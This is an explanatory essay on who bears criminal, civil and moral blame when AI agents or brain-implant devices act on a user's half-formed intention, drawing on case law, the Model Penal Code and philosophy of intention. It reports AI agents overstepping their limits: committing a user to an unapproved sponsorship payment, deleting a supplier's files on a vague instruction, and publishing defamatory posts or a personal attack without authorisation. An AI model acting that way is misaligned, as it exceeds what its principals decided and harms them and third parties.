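# Who is to blame when an AI agent or brain implant acts on a half-formed intention

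## Acts carried out before a person has decided

An AI agent is software that plans steps toward a goal and carries them out with tools such as email, payments or code. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands for a computer, a limb or a voice. Both act on behalf of a principal, usually the user, and rely on intent inference, which means estimating what the principal wants done when the evidence is incomplete. It is incomplete because people leave things out of their instructions and brain signals are noisy.

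A system may estimate what a person wants before the person has decided. Half-formed intentions, which fall short of a settled decision, include urges people never act on, wishes they would drop if anyone asked, goals with no chosen means, and plans that still depend on some condition. A human assistant who hears one will usually check before doing anything drastic. An AI agent with access to a server, or a robotic arm controlled by a brain implant, can act on it before anyone has checked. If someone then loses money or gets hurt, the blame might belong to the principal (the person the system acts for), the developer (whoever designed and trained the system), the deployer (whoever configured it and offered it to users, if that was someone else), or no one.

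*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on American tort law, recounts the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman wanted to get into Davos but had not decided to pay that much for it. When he told the organizers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

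### Mara and Tom

Two invented cases are easier to work with than Heyneman's, because their facts can be varied at will.

Late at night, Mara writes to her AI agent about a supplier: "I'm done with Hartley. I want them gone." The agent deletes Hartley's files from a shared server, causing a loss of $80,000. Her message could have meant several things, such as ending the contract, finding another supplier, or just never having to read another email from Hartley, and she had not decided which she wanted.

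Tom is paralysed and uses a robotic arm driven by an implant in his brain. During a quarrel with his brother, he feels an urge to push him. The arm pushes his brother before Tom has decided whether to, and his brother breaks a wrist.

Mara deliberately typed and sent a message, but she never chose the deletion. Tom's urge matched what the arm did almost exactly, but he had not yet chosen to do anything.

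### From signal to action

*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an AI agent told to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps (choose a place, search for rooms, book travel, stay within the budget) and carries them out through a web browser, down to downloading the boarding passes. Yao adds that the agent checks the results of each step and may revise its subgoals, so it can depart from what the user meant at any point. This is a big change from a chatbot that drafts an email, where the user still has to decide whether to send it. After Mara sent her message, "gone" became a subgoal about files, and no human looked at that subgoal before the command ran on the server.

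In a BCI, sensors record brain activity, and an algorithm called a decoder translates it into commands and determines when to send them to the device. *Are BMI Prosthetics Uncontrollable Frankensteinian Monsters?*, by Weinberger and Greenbaum, describes several ways this can go wrong (BMI, for brain machine interface, is another name for a BCI). The software may discard a real command as noise. Or, having learned that the user always follows movements A and B with C, it may perform C when the user wants D. An implant in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning movement, can also pick up a plan early. This makes the arm smoother and less tiring to use, but the arm may start moving before the user is aware of having chosen anything. Tom's push is an example. An able-bodied person who feels an urge normally has a brief veto window, a moment in which to stop the act, but Tom's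 arm moved before he had that chance.

Weinberger and Greenbaum worry mostly about crimes that a single movement can complete, such as assault or damage to property, and much less about theft, which takes a series of separate actions. That limit is sensible for a prosthetic arm, but it doesn't reduce the concern about AI agents, which are built to carry out a series of actions.

### The guilty act and the guilty mind

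Criminal lawyers in England and the United States split most offences into two parts. The actus reus, or guilty act, is what the person did and, for many offences, what resulted. The mens rea, or guilty mind, is the state of mind that the offence requires. Under an old Latin maxim, an act does not make a person guilty unless the mind is guilty too.

Criminal guilt ordinarily requires a voluntary act, meaning conduct under the person's control. An influential statement of this rule appears in the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, published in 1962 as a model for US states to adopt or adapt. Under section 2.01, guilt must rest on conduct that "includes a voluntary act" or on a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. Reflexes and movements during sleep are not voluntary acts. The accused may plead automatism, meaning that the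 body moved without the mind's control. Prior fault, meaning earlier blameworthy conduct that caused the loss of control, can defeat or limit this plea.

The word "includes" matters for Mara because a person's conduct can include a voluntary act, such as sending a message, even if the harm came later and in a way she did not choose. In Tom's case, it is unclear whether there was an act at all, because the Code defines an act as "a bodily movement" and his arm is a machine.

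In the plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan set out four grades of mens rea, from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. English lawyers say "intention" where the Code uses "purpose", and the Code treats the two words as equivalent. Strict liability ranks below all four and requires no guilty state of mind about some or all of the offence. The table gives the Code's tests for causing a result, each with a matching version of Mara's case.

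| Level of fault | Test | A Mara who would fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention (purpose) | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | She wrote the message so that the files would disappear |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | She only wanted the contract over, but knew the agent would wipe the files |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from law-abiding conduct | She remembered the agent deleting things on vague orders before, and pressed send anyway |
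| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care | The danger never crossed her mind, though it plainly should have |
| Strict liability | No state of mind about the result is needed | Any of the above, or a Mara who took every care |

Recklessness is worse than negligence because a reckless person sees the risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person fails to see it. The risk need not be large in either case. In Kagan's example, a driver who speeds through a crowded area may be reckless even though the chance of hitting anyone is far below 50%. How much Mara is to blame could depend largely on whether she saw the risk in the seconds before she sent the message, which is hard to prove and which she may not remember.

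Tom's case is harder to classify. He thought of pushing his brother, so it would be odd to say he never thought of the danger. But an urge is not obviously a "conscious object", and he made no decision in which he could have disregarded a risk, except perhaps the decision to use the arm during a quarrel.

These grades have large consequences. Charles Borden faced at most 10 years in prison for illegally possessing a gun, but at least 15 if three of his earlier convictions were for violent felonies. One of the three was for reckless assault, and the Court held that an offence which requires only recklessness does not count as a violent felony.

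Most US states use the Code's classification of mental states, according to The ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute. If a criminal statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness by default, so negligence is not enough. The Code keeps strict liability for minor infractions and for statutes outside the Code whose makers plainly meant to impose it. US federal crimes have no such common scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea*, an overview written for Congress, notes that lawyers often have to read court decisions on a particular statute to learn which mental state it requires, and that some "public welfare" or regulatory offences may require no guilty mind at all. England and Wales have no general criminal code, but the Law Commission describes recklessness in much the same way, as being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it.

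Section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* applies several of these grades to computer damage. Damage includes any impairment to the availability of data, which is the sort of thing Mara's agent caused. Someone who knowingly sends a command and so intentionally causes damage without authorization faces up to ten years in prison for a first offence, if the loss is at least $5,000. Someone who intentionally gets into a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage faces up to five years, if the loss meets the same threshold. If the intruder causes damage and loss with no proven fault about the damage itself, the maximum for a first offence is one year. Both lesser offences require unauthorized access, so it would matter a good deal whether Mara, or her agent, had permission to be on that shared server.

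### Guilt, liability and blame

"Who is to blame?" can mean three different things, and people often slide between them.

In a criminal case, the state must prove every element of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt before it can punish the accused. For example, the Ninth Circuit's *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, requires the jury to be sure that the defendant accessed a computer without authorization, that the defendant recklessly impaired data or a system, and that the computer was of the kind the statute covers.

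Civil liability determines who should compensate an injured party. In England and Wales, and generally in the US, the claimant need only show that their case is more likely true than not. Often no guilty mind is needed. *The Phantom Agent*, an article by Gervais and Nay mainly on US law, describes tort, the law of civil wrongs, as concerned less with moral blame than with design choices, foreseeable risk and the prevention of injury. Contract law depends even less on what the parties were privately thinking. The article's example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which a man signed a paper selling his farm and later insisted that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. By the same reasoning, a person who had only half decided could be bound if their words and conduct reasonably conveyed agreement.

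Moral blame is what people may fairly hold against someone, whatever a court has decided. It has no standard of proof or fixed remedy, and a person can be blamed for their motives and character as well as for the results of what they do.

Suppose Mara wanted only to end the contract, and it never occurred to her that the agent could touch Hartley's files. A prosecutor who had to prove intentional or reckless damage would fail, because she neither intended the damage nor saw the risk. Hartley could still sue her for negligence and argue that a reasonable user would have restricted the agent's access or told it to ask first. She couldn't defend herself by saying she hadn't thought of the danger, because that is nearly the whole of Hartley's complaint. Morally, most people would probably call her careless but blame her less than someone who intended the damage.

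Suppose the evidence is less clear, and a judge thinks it about 70% likely that she foresaw the deletion. That is enough for Hartley to win on that point in a civil case, but not for the state to win on it in a criminal case.

A person can also be open to moral blame when she is unlikely to be held legally liable. Suppose Mara half hoped the files would vanish, but the agent only drafted a polite letter ending the contract. Hartley would have no damaged files to sue over. Section 1030 also punishes attempts, but a vague late-night wish would be weak grounds for a prosecution. A friend who knew what she had been hoping for could still think worse of her.

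### Who could answer for the harm

AI systems have no legal personality in England and Wales, so, as the Law Commission points out, nobody can sue or prosecute them. Weinberger and Greenbaum listed the AI, along with the manufacturer and the user, as possibly criminally liable, but they could not say what it would mean to hold an AI criminally accountable. Gervais and Nay reject the idea outright, arguing that punishment presupposes someone who can be blamed and sanctioned in a morally meaningful way.

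That leaves people and companies. Mara and Tom are the principals. Mara's developer is whoever trained the agent, and Tom's is whoever designed the implant and its decoder. The deployer might be a software firm that sells Mara a product built on another company's model, or a clinic that fits and adjusts Tom's device. Real supply chains are longer. The Law Commission lists separate roles for those who prepare the training data, build the model, fit it into other software, sell the result and use it, and one company may fill several of them. Any negligence claim starts with a duty of care, and it is often unclear which of these parties owes one to the person at the end of the chain.

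The computer-damage section of the U.S. Code lets victims sue a violator for compensation, but not for the negligent design of software, so Hartley would have to sue a careless developer under other law. In the United Kingdom, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act does not extend to pure software, according to Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of a July 2026 statement on liability for AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group. On that reading, the Act would exclude Mara's agent but would not exclude Tom's arm, which is a physical product.

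Lavy also told the Law Gazette that in most real examples, someone's choice to use the AI for a purpose, or sometimes not to use it, causes the harm. He accepted that a gap may remain where the choice was reasonable but harm still followed. The Law Commission calls such cases "liability gaps". Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although no one meets the conditions for it. The two do not always occur together, since a court can order a company to pay for an accident that was nobody's moral fault. Not every gap is a defect in the law. People suffer many losses for which no one has to pay, and the Law Commission asks whether a gap left by AI defeats the purposes of civil and criminal liability.

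## What a half-formed intention is

Someone who writes "I'm done with Hartley. I want them gone" could be in any of five states of mind, from a flash of temper to a firm decision.

| Stage | What the person has | Mara, if this is where she stood |
|---|---|---|
| Passing urge | A pull toward doing something, which may fade before she has thought about it | Hartley's invoice made her furious, and ten minutes later she had half forgotten it |
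| Wish | A lasting preference for some outcome, without taking on the job of bringing it about | She would be glad never to deal with Hartley again, but isn't going to do anything about it |
| Goal without chosen means | A commitment to an outcome, with the way of getting there still open | She has made up her mind to stop using Hartley and hasn't thought about how |
| Conditional or partial plan | Some chosen means, with a condition unmet or steps missing | If Friday's delivery is late, she will end the contract and clear Hartley's files off the server |
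| Settled decision | A particular act chosen, and the question closed | She has decided to delete the files tonight |

Every row except the last describes a half-formed intention. The scale draws on distinctions that philosophers of action made for other purposes, and no statute or court uses it.

We can't tell from Mara's words which stage she had reached, because "I'm done" sounds like a decision but people usually say "I want" to express a wish. Better evidence would be whether she felt the same once the anger had gone, whether she had started looking for ways to drop Hartley, whether she had picked one, and whether she was still waiting for anything. Her agent had only the message and perhaps some old emails.

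Strength of feeling is a poor guide to whether someone has formed an intention. A person can have a violent urge without intending to act on it, and people carry out some decisions without enthusiasm. In *Degrees of Intention*, McGinn describes a stubborn intuition that intention has no degrees, because nobody makes up their mind only partly.

A person can also be at different stages of intention for different acts. Mara may have firmly decided to stop using Hartley but have no intention at all about the files. Her message then sounds firm because part of it is, and an agent can easily assume she is just as firm about a way of doing it that she never considered.

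### Settling a question

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) that people form intentions about the future, instead of deciding everything at the last moment, because deliberation takes time and they have to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. An intention helps by settling a question. Once Batman has settled on flying home on Sunday, he stops weighing whether to go and works on how to reach the airport. He normally won't reconsider unless a relevant belief or desire changes. He calls this resistance to reconsideration "a defining feature of intention". Desires lack it, however strong they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that, on his theory, even a person's predominant desire falls short of an intention because it need not commit them to acting.

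Bratman counts his intention to make the trip as real even though he hasn't yet chosen between a cab and a bus. On his account, someone with a goal or a partial plan has already settled something but still has to choose the means. Existing plans filter the options: he can't take the afternoon limousine, for example, because he is meeting an old friend. Suppose Mara needs Hartley's technical drawings for an order due in March. If she had worked out for herself how to drop Hartley, she would have ruled out deletion early. An AI agent without information about the March order can't apply that filter for her.

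Donald Davidson, whom Bratman criticises, identified an intention with an unconditional judgment that the action is desirable. He compared an intention for the future to an interim report, since it rests on what the person knows and believes now. Suppose Mara concludes at midnight, without reservation, that deleting the files would be best, but she never acts on a midnight conclusion until she has reviewed it at breakfast. Davidson's account would treat her decision as settled, while Bratman's would not, because she has kept the question open.

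In *Free Will and Science* (2011), Alfred Mele distinguishes proximal intentions, which are about what to do straight away, from distal intentions, which are about what to do later. If Mara decided to delete the files when the contract ends in March, she has a settled distal intention, and an agent that deletes them tonight takes away the months in which she might have changed her mind. Mele also separates intending from deciding, which he describes as a momentary act of forming an intention, prompted by uncertainty about what to do. A man who unlocks his office door every morning intends to unlock it but has nothing to decide. If Mara always wipes the folders of suppliers she drops, she too could have intended the deletion without making any decision that night. She would still belong in the last row of the table, because she had already settled what to do.

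Plans with a back-up are harder to classify. Richard Holton's example, which Avery Archer discusses in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, is a man with badly overdue library books. He plans to drop them off on the way home, but he knows he may forget, so he also packs his laptop to renew them online. He won't do both, yet it would be irrational for him to leave either the books or the laptop behind. Holton concludes that the man has two partial intentions, each accompanied by an alternative aimed at the same end. (Bratman's partial plans, by contrast, are plans with missing steps.) Carl Ginet, in a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, thinks the man has an ordinary conditional intention to return the books if he remembers and renew them if he doesn't. Archer objects that a conditional intention can't explain why the man has to pack the laptop, and prefers to say that the man intends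 to try each plan.

The dispute matters if Mara has a backup plan. She means to have her lawyer end the contract and, if that fails, to wipe the shared folder so that Hartley walks away. The agent wipes it at once. On Holton's account, the agent did something she partially intended. On Ginet's, she intended to delete the folder only if the lawyer failed, and the agent ignored that condition. Ginet's account better fits the ordinary verdict that the agent acted too soon.

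### Whose desire is it?

Harry Frankfurt was more concerned with whether a desire is the person's own than with how settled it is. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, quotes him arguing that people are passive toward some events in their minds, as they are toward some movements of their bodies, and that these mental events are not, strictly, attributable to them. In Frankfurt's best-known cases, an unwilling addict takes a drug because of a craving he wishes would not move him, and is not morally responsible for taking it. A willing addict, who is glad of his craving, is morally responsible for taking the drug. Teaching notes from Pomona College describe a third figure, the wanton, who has no view about which of his desires should move him.

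Which of the five stages a person has reached doesn't determine whether he endorses his desire. The unwilling addict may have planned his purchase days ahead, so Bratman and Mele could both credit him with a settled intention, while Frankfurt would deny that the desire behind it is fully his. Tom, by contrast, might think his brother deserves a push and welcome the urge to give him one, but on Mele's account it would remain an urge because Tom hasn't decided anything. Or the quarrel may have moved too fast for Tom to take any view of the urge, which would make him something like the wanton for that half-second.

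Scanlon doubts that people can clear themselves morally by disowning an attitude. He argues that someone who is greedy or envious but behaves perfectly through willpower still has a fault, although rejecting the feeling counts in that person's favour. He gives particular weight to attitudes that recur, so a daily urge to hit his brother would reveal more about Tom's character than one flash of temper. A court trying him for the broken wrist would need much more than a judgment about his character.

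### Preparation and attempt

None of the five stages is a crime by itself in England or the United States. Mara commits no offence just by deciding, however firmly, to delete Hartley's files. Someone acting alone can usually be punished only once they attempt the crime.

In England and Wales, section 1 of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, *Attempting to commit an offence*, applies to a person who intends to commit an offence and does something "more than merely preparatory" toward it. Section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code, reprinted in Open Casebook's *MPC 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, is more detailed and in some cases covers earlier acts. It applies to anyone who purposely takes a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, as long as the step strongly corroborates the criminal purpose. Lying in wait for the victim or scouting the scene can be enough. According to a treatise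 section, *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, the Code rests on the premise that a person acting with such a purpose is dangerous enough to justify intervention, even if the crime is still some way off. The corroboration requirement is meant to guard against mistaken convictions.

American courts don't all use the Code's test. A criminal law textbook from Lumen Learning lists three others. Under one of them, probable desistance, courts consider whether the accused had gone so far that they were unlikely to turn back.

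Some philosophers would question whether there is a sharp line between intending to do something and starting to do it. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links to Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Thompson, anyone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however little they have done. The entry raises a doubt about this view with the example of baking, where buying flour and eggs looks like preparation and turning on the oven a week later looks like starting. Criminal courts have to draw some such line, whether or not it marks a deep difference.

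AI agents remove many of the steps between preparing to do something and starting to do it. To delete the files by hand, Mara would have had to log in, find the folder, select its contents and confirm. Each step would have been some evidence of her purpose, and she could have stopped at any of them. With an agent, she types one sentence. If she had decided to delete the files and believed the message would get it done without further action from her, sending it could itself be an attempt under the Code's separate clause for people who have done everything they think they need to do.

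If Mara only wished Hartley gone, she falls outside that clause, because she neither aimed at the deletion nor believed her message would cause it. If she saw a risk of it and sent the message anyway, she may have been reckless, but recklessness about a result isn't enough for an attempt under the Code. It can be enough for some completed offences. Under some statutes, then, she might be guilty only if the agent completes the deletion, even though her state of mind would be the same if it crashed first.

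Suppose she did decide, pressed send, and cancelled the task a minute later, before the agent reached the files. The Code gives her the defence of renunciation if she gave up the crime completely and voluntarily. She can't use it if she stopped because Hartley's technicians had noticed the login, was only putting the deletion off until Monday, or had switched to a similar victim. Connecticut has the defence in nearly the same words (FindLaw, *Connecticut General Statutes § 53a-49*), and Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Voluntary Abandonment as a Defense to Attempt* (2015) reports that many jurisdictions allow it.

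In English law, a person who helps with a crime can sometimes escape liability by withdrawing, but the person committing it can't once preparation has become an attempt. *Withdrawal from attempts?* argues that English courts could and should allow both to use this defence. The defence only helps someone who has time to stop, and an AI agent may delete a folder within seconds.

### Why leave room between wish and deed

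The case for holding back punishment until someone has acted rests on three premises:

1. Before a person acts, nobody else can reliably tell a wish from a decision.
2. The state should not punish people for what they think or want.
3. A person who has not yet acted may still stop, and the law should leave them that chance.

From these it follows that punishment should wait for conduct that goes some way toward the crime.

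People now write their wishes down, often in messages to AI agents. The premise about proof holds when these messages are vague and weakens as they become more specific. Yao proposes using the log of exchanges between user and agent as the main evidence in tort cases, but concedes that a user's intent is notoriously hard to prove from vague instructions. A log would show that Mara typed "I want them gone", but not which of the five stages she was at. If she had typed "delete the folder tonight, before they can copy it", there would be much less to argue about.

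A prosecutor could reply to the freedom-of-thought premise that Mara did more than think. She sent a message to a system that could act on it, and sending a message is conduct. That seems right, so the premise protects her less than it protects Tom, whose urge left his head only because a device was reading his brain. Scanlon's point that attitudes are open to moral criticism doesn't undermine the premise, which concerns only punishment by the state.

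The premise about stopping puts victims at risk. If the police must wait to see whether a man with a plan and a weapon changes his mind, sometimes he won't. A legislature could also impose liability earlier and rely on the renunciation defence to reward people who turn back, which is roughly what the Code does. Few people probably know the defence exists, so it can hardly be what persuades them to stop. The premise is more convincing as an argument about fairness, because punishing someone who would have stopped means punishing them for something they were only predicted to do.

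All of this is about punishment. Hartley has lost $80,000 whether Mara had an urge or a plan, and the reasons against convicting her don't rule out making her or someone else pay for the loss.

### The king and the coworker

At Christmas 1170, Henry II of England raged about Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury. The famous line, "Will no one rid me of this turbulent priest?", is a later version of what he said. Edward Grim, a clerk who was wounded trying to protect Becket, wrote that the king rebuked his household for letting a low-born cleric treat their lord with contempt. Four knights crossed the Channel and killed Becket in his cathedral on 29 December.

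Henry's place on the scale depends on the wording. Grim's version expresses anger and perhaps a wish, but makes no request. The famous version sounds more like a goal without chosen means, because a king could be rid of an archbishop through arrest or exile as well as murder. In either version, the knights added the killing, much as Mara's agent added the deletion. Historians still can't be sure what Henry said, let alone what he wanted, which partly supports the premise about proof.

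A low place on the scale doesn't clear Henry morally. He knew he was talking to armed men who had good reason to treat a king's wishes as orders. He later swore that he had neither ordered nor wanted the killing, but he accepted that his angry words might have prompted it, and he did public penance. Whether such words amount to soliciting a crime is a separate legal question.

*When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, gives an example in which the speaker has done even less. An artificial agent that has lived with its owner for years overhears the owner complaining about a coworker. It logs on to Twitter in the owner's name and posts vicious lies that do lasting damage to the coworker's reputation. The owner had at most an urge or a wish, may have only wanted to grumble, and wasn't talking to the agent.

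On those facts, a charge of attempt would fail because there was no intent. A civil claim is harder to dismiss. Stanford HAI suggests that the coworker might sue the owner, who had authorised the agent to tweet, and that the owner might in turn blame the manufacturer. The owner might deserve some moral criticism for spite, if the complaints were spiteful and frequent, and perhaps for letting a machine that listens all day post in public, but that is different from being to blame for the lies.

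The example was speculative in 2021. Yao recounts a February 2026 report that an autonomous coding agent wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code contribution. Its operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, submit fixes, write blog posts and respond to activity on the site, and did not review the post before it appeared. Nothing in Yao's account suggests that the operator had any feelings about the maintainer. If the operator had none, then he or she had not formed even an urge to attack the maintainer, let alone an intention, and could be blamed only for letting the agent publish unsupervised.

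### Never getting to reconsider

If Mara had done the job herself, or used a human assistant who checked with her, she would have had to think about the deletion at least once before it happened. That pause matters most in the early stages of an intention. Bratman's settled intentions resist reconsideration for a good reason, which is that the person has usually weighed the alternatives already, and weighing them again takes time and can upset other plans. If Mara had decided to delete the files, an agent that asked her three times whether she was sure would defeat part of the purpose of planning. A wish doesn't warrant the same protection from reconsideration. Mara had not yet weighed anything, so the agent's question would have made her consider the deletion for the first time.

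The same goes for Tom. Mele points out that a person who becomes conscious of an urge might treat it as a signal to act or to decide whether to act. A decoder that moves the arm in response to the urge alone removes that choice, and Tom learns what he has "done" by watching the arm move.

At breakfast Mara might well have wanted Hartley gone as much as she had at midnight, but she would also have remembered the order due in March.

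## Voluntary acts and automatism in the courts

If a prosecutor charged Tom with assault, his lawyer would probably begin by arguing that Tom hadn't done anything, because the arm pushed his brother while Tom watched. This differs from claiming that he meant no harm, and in England and the United States it can be an answer even to a strict liability offence.

### Muscles, movement and control

In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, described an act as a muscular contraction that the person wills. This definition excludes the act's consequences. If a woman lays dynamite around a house and presses the detonator, those are her acts, and the death of the man inside is a result. If somebody grabs her arm and swings it into a bystander, she hasn't acted, because she didn't will the movement.

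By the same reasoning, Mara's acts were her finger movements as she typed and pressed send. The voluntary act requirement therefore helps her very little, and her defence has to rest on her state of mind or on the agent's part in what followed.

The Model Penal Code also starts from bodily movement, but it contains no theory of willing. Section 2.01 excludes reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, and conduct under hypnosis from voluntary acts. A final clause also excludes any other movement that isn't "a product of the effort or determination of the actor". Habits count as voluntary, so a smoker who lights a cigarette without noticing has acted. A man who robs a bank because a gang is holding his daughter has also acted voluntarily, because he moved his own limbs, and his defence is duress.

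The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted the idea that people act by willing their muscles to move, since they rarely think about their muscles. He suggested that a movement is involuntary when it is not part of anything the person believes he is doing. If a man is reaching for the salt and his hand jerks and knocks over a glass, the jerk is involuntary because it is not part of reaching for the salt, which is what he believes he is doing.

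All of these accounts have trouble with cases where the accused person doesn't move. A father who lets his baby starve may not have contracted any relevant muscle, so Holmes's definition needs a separate rule for him. The Code's rule on failures to act supplies one, if the law required him to act. Possession needs another rule, because someone with drugs in a drawer may be sitting still. The Code treats possession as an act if she knowingly received the drugs, or knew she had them for long enough to get rid of them.

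Douglas Husak, an American philosopher of criminal law, takes these exceptions as evidence that criminal liability requires control rather than an act. He argues that people should not be liable for a state of affairs they could not have prevented, whether it is an action, a consequence or something else. This one test covers the starving baby, the drugs in the drawer and an ordinary punch, and it explains why people are not liable for a spasm.

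The 1933 English case *R v Larsonneur* shows why Husak's view is attractive. A Frenchwoman who no longer had permission to stay in Britain went to Ireland. The Irish authorities deported her, and police brought her back to Wales in custody. The English appeal court upheld her conviction for being found in the United Kingdom without permission. On Husak's view, the conviction was wrong because she couldn't have stayed away.

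The two views give different answers when a device moves while the body stays still. Suppose a paralysed man deliberately strangles someone with a thought-controlled arm. Holmes's definition, taken literally, implies that he hasn't acted because no muscle contracted, and that is hard to accept. On the control view, he has acted because he could have kept the arm still.

The control view has problems of its own. People can prevent some of their own intentions, so a legislature that relied on control alone would need another principle to keep it from punishing mere plans. Control also comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how hard a thing must be to prevent before it counts as outside a person's control. Holmes's definition at least gives a court something definite to look for.

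Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *Responsibility Between Neuroscience and Criminal Law*, also treat control as a condition of criminal liability, alongside the ability to understand what one is doing. They point out that English law presumes adults to be responsible unless a justification or excuse defeats the presumption. The prosecutor therefore doesn't have to open the case by showing that Tom was in control of himself, and it is up to Tom to give the court some reason to doubt it.

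### What automatism means

The leading English discussion of automatism is the House of Lords' decision in *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961), an appeal from a murder conviction in Northern Ireland. George Bratty strangled Josephine Fitzsimmons after giving her a lift. He told the police that he had "some terrible feeling" and then "a sort of a blackness". His lawyers argued that he might have had a seizure caused by psychomotor epilepsy. They asked the jury to find automatism or, failing that, an inability to form the intent for murder or, as a last resort, insanity. The judge let the jury consider only insanity, which it rejected, and the law lords dismissed Bratty's appeal.

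Lord Denning, one of the judges, defined an involuntary act as one "done by the muscles without any control by the mind", such as a spasm, reflex or convulsion. He also included acts by a person who doesn't know what he is doing, for example because of concussion or sleepwalking. So automatism can rest on a lack of control or a lack of awareness. Tom was awake and saw everything, so only lack of control could apply to him, and Denning described that in terms of muscles.

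Denning then said that an act isn't involuntary merely because the person can't remember it afterwards, didn't intend or foresee its consequences, or "could not control his impulse to do it". The point about consequences rules out one argument Mara might have tried. A killer who knew what he was doing can't defend himself by saying he couldn't resist the impulse, although in some places he may be able to argue diminished responsibility, which reduces murder to manslaughter.

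Bratty lost because the only cause anyone had suggested for his blackout was epilepsy, which all the doctors classed as a disease of the mind. That made it a matter for the insanity defence, and once the jury had rejected insanity, nothing was left to support automatism. The court was also sceptical of him. He had described the terrible feeling as a wish to put his arms round the girl, and the judges thought he had made an advance, met resistance and attacked her, which would mean he had acted on an impulse and not as an automaton.

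### How much control must be lost

Many English automatism cases are about driving. In *Hill v Baxter* (1958), a driver went through a halt sign, hit another car and said he had blacked out. The magistrates believed and acquitted him. The High Court held that they should not have acquitted him, because he had offered no evidence of anything that could have caused a blackout.

The judges accepted that a person in the driver's seat may not really be driving, and discussed someone attacked by a swarm of bees. The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability* (2013), a summary of its proposals on insanity and automatism, uses the bees as its standard example. The swarm gets into the car, the driver swerves and hits a pedestrian, and the driver is not guilty. This driver is conscious throughout and knows what is going wrong. The example helps Tom because it means that a defendant can plead automatism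 without having been unconscious.

Automatism requires a total loss of control. *Watmore v Jenkins* (1962) requires "a complete destruction of voluntary control", a definition that the Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) cites as well known. In *Broome v Perkins* (1987), a diabetic with low blood sugar drove erratically for about five miles, but he veered away from one vehicle and braked behind a queue of traffic. The High Court held him guilty of driving without due care because he must have had some control for some of the time to do those things.

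*Attorney-General's Reference No 2 of 1992* took the same approach. A lorry driver drove along the hard shoulder of a motorway and hit a stationary van, killing two people. An expert said that the monotony of the road had put him into a trance-like state called "driving without awareness", but accepted that a driver in this state can still steer and will usually respond to a strong stimulus. The jury acquitted the driver. The Attorney General then asked the Court of Appeal to rule on the law, which it could do without affecting the acquittal. The court held that driving without awareness wasn't automatism, which requires a total loss of control, not just impaired, reduced or partial control.

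The strict standard makes bogus claims harder to sustain, and the danger of driving is a reason to be strict, but the standard is still rather harsh. A driver with a tenth of his normal control may be unable to avoid the crash, and on Husak's view that inability should be what matters.

Courts have been more generous to defendants who weren't conscious at all. Huey Newton, a founder of the Black Panther Party, stood trial for killing a police officer during a street confrontation in Oakland, California, in 1967. Newton, who had been shot in the abdomen, testified that he remembered a sensation like hot soup on his stomach, then shots, and then very little until he reached a hospital. A doctor told the court that such a wound could cause shock and unconsciousness for up to half an hour. The jury convicted Newton of voluntary manslaughter. In *People v. Newton* (1970), the Court of Appeal reversed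 the conviction because the judge had not told the jury that unconsciousness is a complete defence if the defendant didn't bring it on himself. The court held that a person can be unconscious in this sense while still moving about and even firing a gun. Two further trials ended without a verdict, and the prosecution dropped the charges.

The best-known sleepwalking case is that of Kenneth Parks in Canada, which *An International Comparison and Review of Self-Induced Intoxication Causing Automatism* (Glancy, Patel and colleagues, 2023) recounts. Parks had a large gambling debt and was due to discuss it with his in-laws the next day. In the middle of the night, he drove 23 kilometres to their house, stabbed his mother-in-law to death and nearly killed his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and confessed. Five medical experts agreed that he had been sleepwalking. He had a history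 of it, and sleep disorders ran in his family. The jury acquitted him, and in 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

Parks steered a car for 23 kilometres, so he was responding to the road at least as well as the driver in *Broome v Perkins*. If the two outcomes are consistent, the reason is that Parks wasn't aware of what he was doing, so his skill at the wheel didn't count as control by his mind. Someone who is awake, as Tom is, and pleads automatism has to meet the stricter test of showing that he had no control at all.

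### Internal and external causes

In England, when a defendant's mind had no control over an act, the verdict depends on the cause. If the cause came from outside the body, lawyers call the condition sane automatism, and the court acquits outright. If the cause was a malfunction of the body itself, they call it insane automatism, and the defendant has to plead insanity.

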